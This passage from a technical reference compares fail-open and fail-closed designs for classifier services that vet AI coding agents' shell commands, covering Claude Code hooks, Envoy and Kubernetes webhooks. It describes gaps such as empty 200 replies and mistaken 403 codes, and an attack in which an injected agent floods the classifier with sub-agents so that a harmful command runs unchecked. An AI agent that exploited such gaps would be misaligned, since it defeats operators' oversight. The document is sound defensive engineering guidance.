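Errors need particular care because the command itself may cause them. If an oddly quoted command crashes the service's parser, a fail-open enforcement point runs that command every time. Liu and colleagues have CARE deny a command it can't parse only if the command contains a high-risk word, so their rule covers only part of this problem.

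### Claude Code's opposite defaults

By default, Claude Code doesn't block a command when an HTTP hook fails. Anthropic says this applies if the connection fails, the request times out, the status code is outside the 200s, or the response body is unreadable. The command then goes through Claude Code's normal permission checks. In Manual mode the user may get a prompt, and in auto mode Anthropic's own classifier may review the command. In the mode that skips permission checks, the command normally runs.

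A developer might mistakenly program the service to answer a dangerous command with status 403, the web's usual code for "forbidden". Claude Code treats that as a failed hook and carries on. To deny the command, the service must return a success status such as 200 and put the denial in the body, in a field called `permissionDecision`. The sample reply earlier in this reference uses a `verdict` field instead, so it would not stop anything in Claude Code by default.

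Since version 2.1.295, an operator can set `onFailure: "block"` on an HTTP hook so that all these failures block the command. The exception is a success status with an empty body. Claude Code treats this as a hook with nothing to report, so the command still proceeds. A misconfigured proxy between the agent and the service could return such a reply to every request.

An operator can close this gap by requiring the service to return "allow" before a command can run. Anthropic explains that in `dontAsk` mode, Claude Code denies every call that would otherwise prompt the user, but a hook can approve calls. An empty reply from the service then leaves the command blocked. Commands covered by the operator's own allow rules or Claude Code's built-in list of read-only commands can still run without the service's approval.

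By contrast, a hook callback in Anthropic's Agent SDK that exceeds its time limit blocks the tool call. On Windows, a failed hook script can also block the call if Claude Code doesn't find Git Bash, a command-line program. The same script may stop blocking once someone installs Git for Windows, so testing it on only one laptop could mislead an operator.

Anthropic made its own classifier fail closed. If the server returns no verdict in auto mode, Claude Code denies the action and tells Claude whether a retry might help. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, the turn ends. Hooks probably have a different default because people also use them to format code and send notifications, and a broken formatter shouldn't stop an agent from working.

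### Defaults in other systems

PayPal's gateway uses Envoy as its proxy. In the sample settings in Envoy's *External Authorization*, the authorisation service has 0.25 seconds to answer, and Envoy refuses the request if no answer arrives. An older reference on pkg.go.dev, a documentation site for Go, also lists refusal as the default. The caller then gets status 403 unless the operator chooses another code, according to *ext auth server*, a reference page from Solo.io. Since 403 can also mean that the service refused the request, an operator who copies this design should log outages separately.

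Kubernetes has a similar mechanism, the admission webhook, through which an outside server approves or rejects changes to a cluster. By default, Kubernetes rejects a change if the server fails, according to its *Admission Webhook Good Practices*. Some products override that default, such as KEDA, which adjusts how many copies of a program run. KEDA's *Admission Webhooks* describes webhooks that let changes through when their server is unavailable.

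PayPal sets the failure policy separately for each component. Sasidharan and colleagues argue that access rules should not silently stop working during an outage, but that a monitoring failure must never stop traffic.

| Failure in PayPal's gateway | Result | Closest equivalent for commands |
|---|---|---|
| The control service is unavailable | Reject the request | The classifier service is down |
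| A data-protection check can't finish | Don't send the request | The classifier can't finish judging a command |
| A spending rule causes an error | Deny if the rule is in force, log if it is in shadow mode | A new rule has a bug |
| The rules are invalid at start-up | Don't start | The classifier can't load its rules |
| The metrics service is unavailable | Let traffic continue | The monitoring server is down |

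If an operator makes the classifier save every verdict before sending it, this separation is partly lost, because a full disk could then stop every agent.

Refusing to start when the rules are invalid is safe at PayPal because all requests have to pass through the gateway. If a classifier behind a fail-open hook did the same, every command would run unchecked.

### A hundred commands without a verdict

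Suppose a service is available 99.9% of the time and the agents run 100,000 commands a day, spread evenly:

```
100,000 × 0.001 = 100 commands without a verdict
86,400 seconds × 0.001 = 86 seconds without service
```

The average is the same for one shared service and for 200 sidecars, but the failures follow a different pattern.

| | Shared service | 200 independent sidecars |
|---|---|---|
| Commands without a verdict per day | 100 | 100 |
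| Possible pattern | One 86-second outage for every agent | Half a command per agent, at scattered times |
| Chance that some agent lacks a classifier at a given moment | 0.1% | 18% |
| Chance that all agents lack one | 0.1% | Practically zero |

A shared service may also run for months without trouble and then fail for hours. 0.1% of a year is almost nine hours, or 36,500 commands. The sidecars are less independent than the table assumes, because they run the same software and a bad policy release can break them all.

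The number of commands left without a verdict falls in proportion to the service's downtime. PayPal reports 99.999% availability for its gateway, which would leave about one command a day without a verdict. Two copies of a 99.9% service would leave one every ten days, but only if they failed independently.

If the enforcement point fails open, 100 commands a day run unchecked. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a dangerous command gets through this way about once every ten days. CARE would miss about 24 dangerous commands a day while working normally, so random outages would add very little.

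If the enforcement point fails closed and holds each command until the service returns, the average wait in an 86-second outage is 43 seconds. For 100 commands, the waits total about 72 minutes, or 22 seconds per agent. If it refuses the commands immediately instead, agents may waste steps looking for another way or abandon a long job. Holding commands therefore causes little delay in a short outage, but in a three-hour outage it would stop the whole fleet, which would normally run about 12,500 commands in that time.

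### Choosing between the two

The estimate for failing open assumes that outages are random, but an agent that follows injected instructions could cause one. It could start many sub-agents, fill the classifier's queue until requests time out, and then propose a harmful command. A system that fails open would run that command without checking it.

Fail-open outages are also harder to notice because the agents keep working normally, whereas fail-closed outages soon produce complaints. An operator who chooses to fail open therefore needs an alarm that counts commands that run without a verdict.

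The case for failing open comes mainly from Kubernetes. iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings* recommends it for most policy checks, unless the operator can prove that the checking server is more available than whatever it guards. The lesson describes a deadlock in which recovering from a server failure requires cluster changes that the failed server must approve. Outshift by Cisco warns that a single failed webhook request can keep Kubernetes components from starting and eventually bring down the whole cluster.

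The same deadlock could occur with agents. If a company uses an agent to restart broken services and the classifier breaks, a fail-closed enforcement point blocks the agent's command to restart it. The company can avoid this by giving a person or an automatic restart system a way to repair the classifier that works while the classifier is down.

Frequent stops can also lead people to turn off the check. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips permission checks. Those users were avoiding prompts rather than outages, but an unreliable classifier would give people another reason to skip the checks.

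Failing closed is the better default for agents with access to production systems or valuable data. A later check can often find and correct a bad Kubernetes setting, but it can't undo a password leak, and a short wait does an agent little harm. Failing open is reasonable in a disposable sandbox with no credentials or outside network access, where an unchecked command can destroy little of value.

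### Middle courses

Several designs avoid both extremes. For the 100 commands that get no verdict, they compare roughly as follows.

| Policy | Commands that run with no check | Commands stopped or delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open | 100 | 0 |
| Fail closed | 0 | 100 |
| Local rules take over | 0 | About 2 harmless ones, plus any that the rules find dangerous |
| Only read-only commands run | 50, if half of the commands only read | 50 |
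| A person decides | 0 | 100, taking 50 minutes at 30 seconds each |

The figure for local rules uses the 1.82% false-positive rate of CARE without its LLM judge. On commands that resemble the outside collections, the rules would probably stop more. Losing the judge doesn't lower CARE's detection rate, but it would lower AgentTrust's, because AgentTrust's judge catches dangerous actions that the rules miss. An operator should measure how well the rules work without the judge before relying on them as a fallback.

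A design with rules beside each agent and a shared judge has a built-in fallback, because the rules can still decide most commands when the judge is down. At the rate in CARE's main test, only about four of every 100 commands during an outage would need the judge, and the enforcement point can refuse those.

When Claude Code's classifier is down, the file reads, searches and project edits that normally skip it still work, according to Anthropic's *Error reference*. Shell commands are harder to sort into safe and unsafe. `cat notes.txt` only reads a file, but adding `> settings.txt` makes it overwrite another. Even a read-only command can put a password into the conversation, where a later command could send it out.

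Human review works best when it is reserved for a few important commands. After an outage, a person with 100 requests waiting is likely to approve most of them without reading carefully, as users already do with ordinary prompts. Unattended agents may have nobody to ask. On November 6, 2026, Anthropic added a setting, `permissions.denyInsteadOfPrompting`, that denies calls that would otherwise prompt a person for approval, so the agent can carry on with other work.

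In Kubernetes, webhooks that alter requests can fail open if a second check examines the final result before the cluster accepts it. Similarly, a coding agent could keep working on a separate copy of a project during an outage, with a review before anyone merges the changes. This protects the original files but doesn't stop the agent from sending data elsewhere.

### Time limits and retries

The default time limit is 10 minutes for an HTTP hook in Claude Code, 10 seconds for a Kubernetes webhook (*Admission Controllers*, kubernetes-docs.pages.dev), and 0.2 seconds in Envoy. If a classifier hangs without closing the connection, a Claude Code agent could wait 10 minutes for each command and then, under the default settings, run it without the classifier's verdict.

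A very short timeout can cause failures, because a burst of commands can delay even a fast classifier by several seconds. The operator should base the timeout on response times during the busiest periods. Envoy's documentation also suggests a longer timeout for a service that needs time to warm up.

The safety check's timeout must also be shorter than the timeout of the program waiting for the result. SysEleven's *Implications of custom WebhookConfigurations* describes Kubernetes programs that time out after 30 seconds and depend on a webhook with the same timeout. By the time the webhook fails open, the program has stopped waiting. A harness that stops a tool call after 30 seconds would have the same problem with a check that has a 30-second timeout.

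Retries can hide a brief failure, but they add load when the service is least able to handle it. If all 200 agents are waiting and each enforcement point retries every second, the service gets 200 requests a second instead of the usual 1.2. A model that handles 20 a second will fall behind. With a one-second time limit, most requests expire in the queue, and the model keeps producing verdicts that arrive too late to use.

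Waiting longer after each failure, called exponential backoff, reduces the load from retries. Claude Code uses it for its own requests to Anthropic's servers, retrying up to ten times. If the wait starts at one second and doubles each time, the retries come after 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63 seconds. A client would therefore make six retries during an 86-second outage, compared with 86 if it retried every second.

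The next retry would come at 127 seconds, which is 41 seconds after the service had recovered. Capping each wait at ten seconds would shorten that delay. Adding a small random amount to each wait keeps the agents from all retrying at the same moment.

### Starting and stopping in the right order

Ordinary containers in a Kubernetes pod start without waiting for one another to be ready, so an agent could propose its first command while the classifier is still loading a multi-gigabyte model. The sidecar feature added in Kubernetes 1.29 helps. The operator lists the classifier among the pod's init containers, which start before the main ones, and sets its `restartPolicy` to `Always` so that it keeps running.

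The operator also needs a start-up check on the classifier, so that Kubernetes starts the agent only after the check succeeds. Otherwise, Kubernetes starts the agent as soon as the classifier's process is running, even if its model hasn't loaded.

This order applies only to the initial start. If the classifier crashes later, Kubernetes restarts it while the agent keeps running, and after repeated crashes the wait before each restart can grow to several minutes. Until the classifier is running again, the fail-open or fail-closed setting determines what happens.

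The order of shutdown matters because agents often delete temporary files or upload results at the end of a job. When a pod stops, Kubernetes normally signals its ordinary containers at about the same time. If the classifier is one of them, it may exit before the agent runs its last commands. A classifier set up with Kubernetes' sidecar feature stops after the agent's container, but both must still finish within the pod's grace period, which is 30 seconds by default.

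Kubernetes' advice for installing webhooks is to start the server first, let requests through if it fails, and begin with a test group. An operator can introduce a shared classifier the same way, by starting it, connecting a few agents and watching for failures before switching it to fail closed. During updates, a new copy should be ready before an old one stops, and the old copy should finish its pending requests before it exits.

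### Health checks and deliberate failures

A health check that only tests whether a port is open can report a classifier as healthy even if it has loaded no rules or allows every command. A better check submits one command that the service must deny, such as `rm -rf /`, and one that it must allow, such as `ls`. This is safe because the service classifies the commands without running them.

Kubernetes can use health checks to stop sending traffic to a container or to restart it. If an overloaded classifier fails a restart check, the restart reduces capacity when agents most need it. The restart check should therefore be simple and slow to fail, while the stricter test with two commands can control whether the classifier gets traffic.

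Health checks test the service but not the enforcement point. To test both, the operator has to cause failures on purpose, starting with a few agents in a disposable environment:

- Stop the service, so that connections fail immediately.
- Pause its process, so that requests hang until the time limit.
- Return status 500.
- Return status 200 with an empty body.
- Return ordinary text instead of a verdict.

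During each failure, the operator asks the agent to run a harmless command that leaves a trace, such as `touch unchecked.txt`. If the enforcement point fails closed, the file should not appear. Anthropic suggests a similar test for `onFailure: "block"`, in which the operator points a hook at a missing script and asks Claude to run `ls`. Claude Code should block the command. The tests should include a sub-agent, because its failures can be harder to notice. Until November 3, 2026, Claude Code's main view showed nothing when auto mode's check produced no answer for a sub-agent's tool call.

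The operator should repeat these tests after every update to the harness, because an update can change the fallback behavior. Before Anthropic's November 6 release, Claude Code fell back on its built-in classifier for calls that the server couldn't check. In some auto mode sessions, including those behind model gateways with telemetry or feature flags turned off, it now asks the user or denies the call, unless the operator chooses to keep using the built-in classifier.
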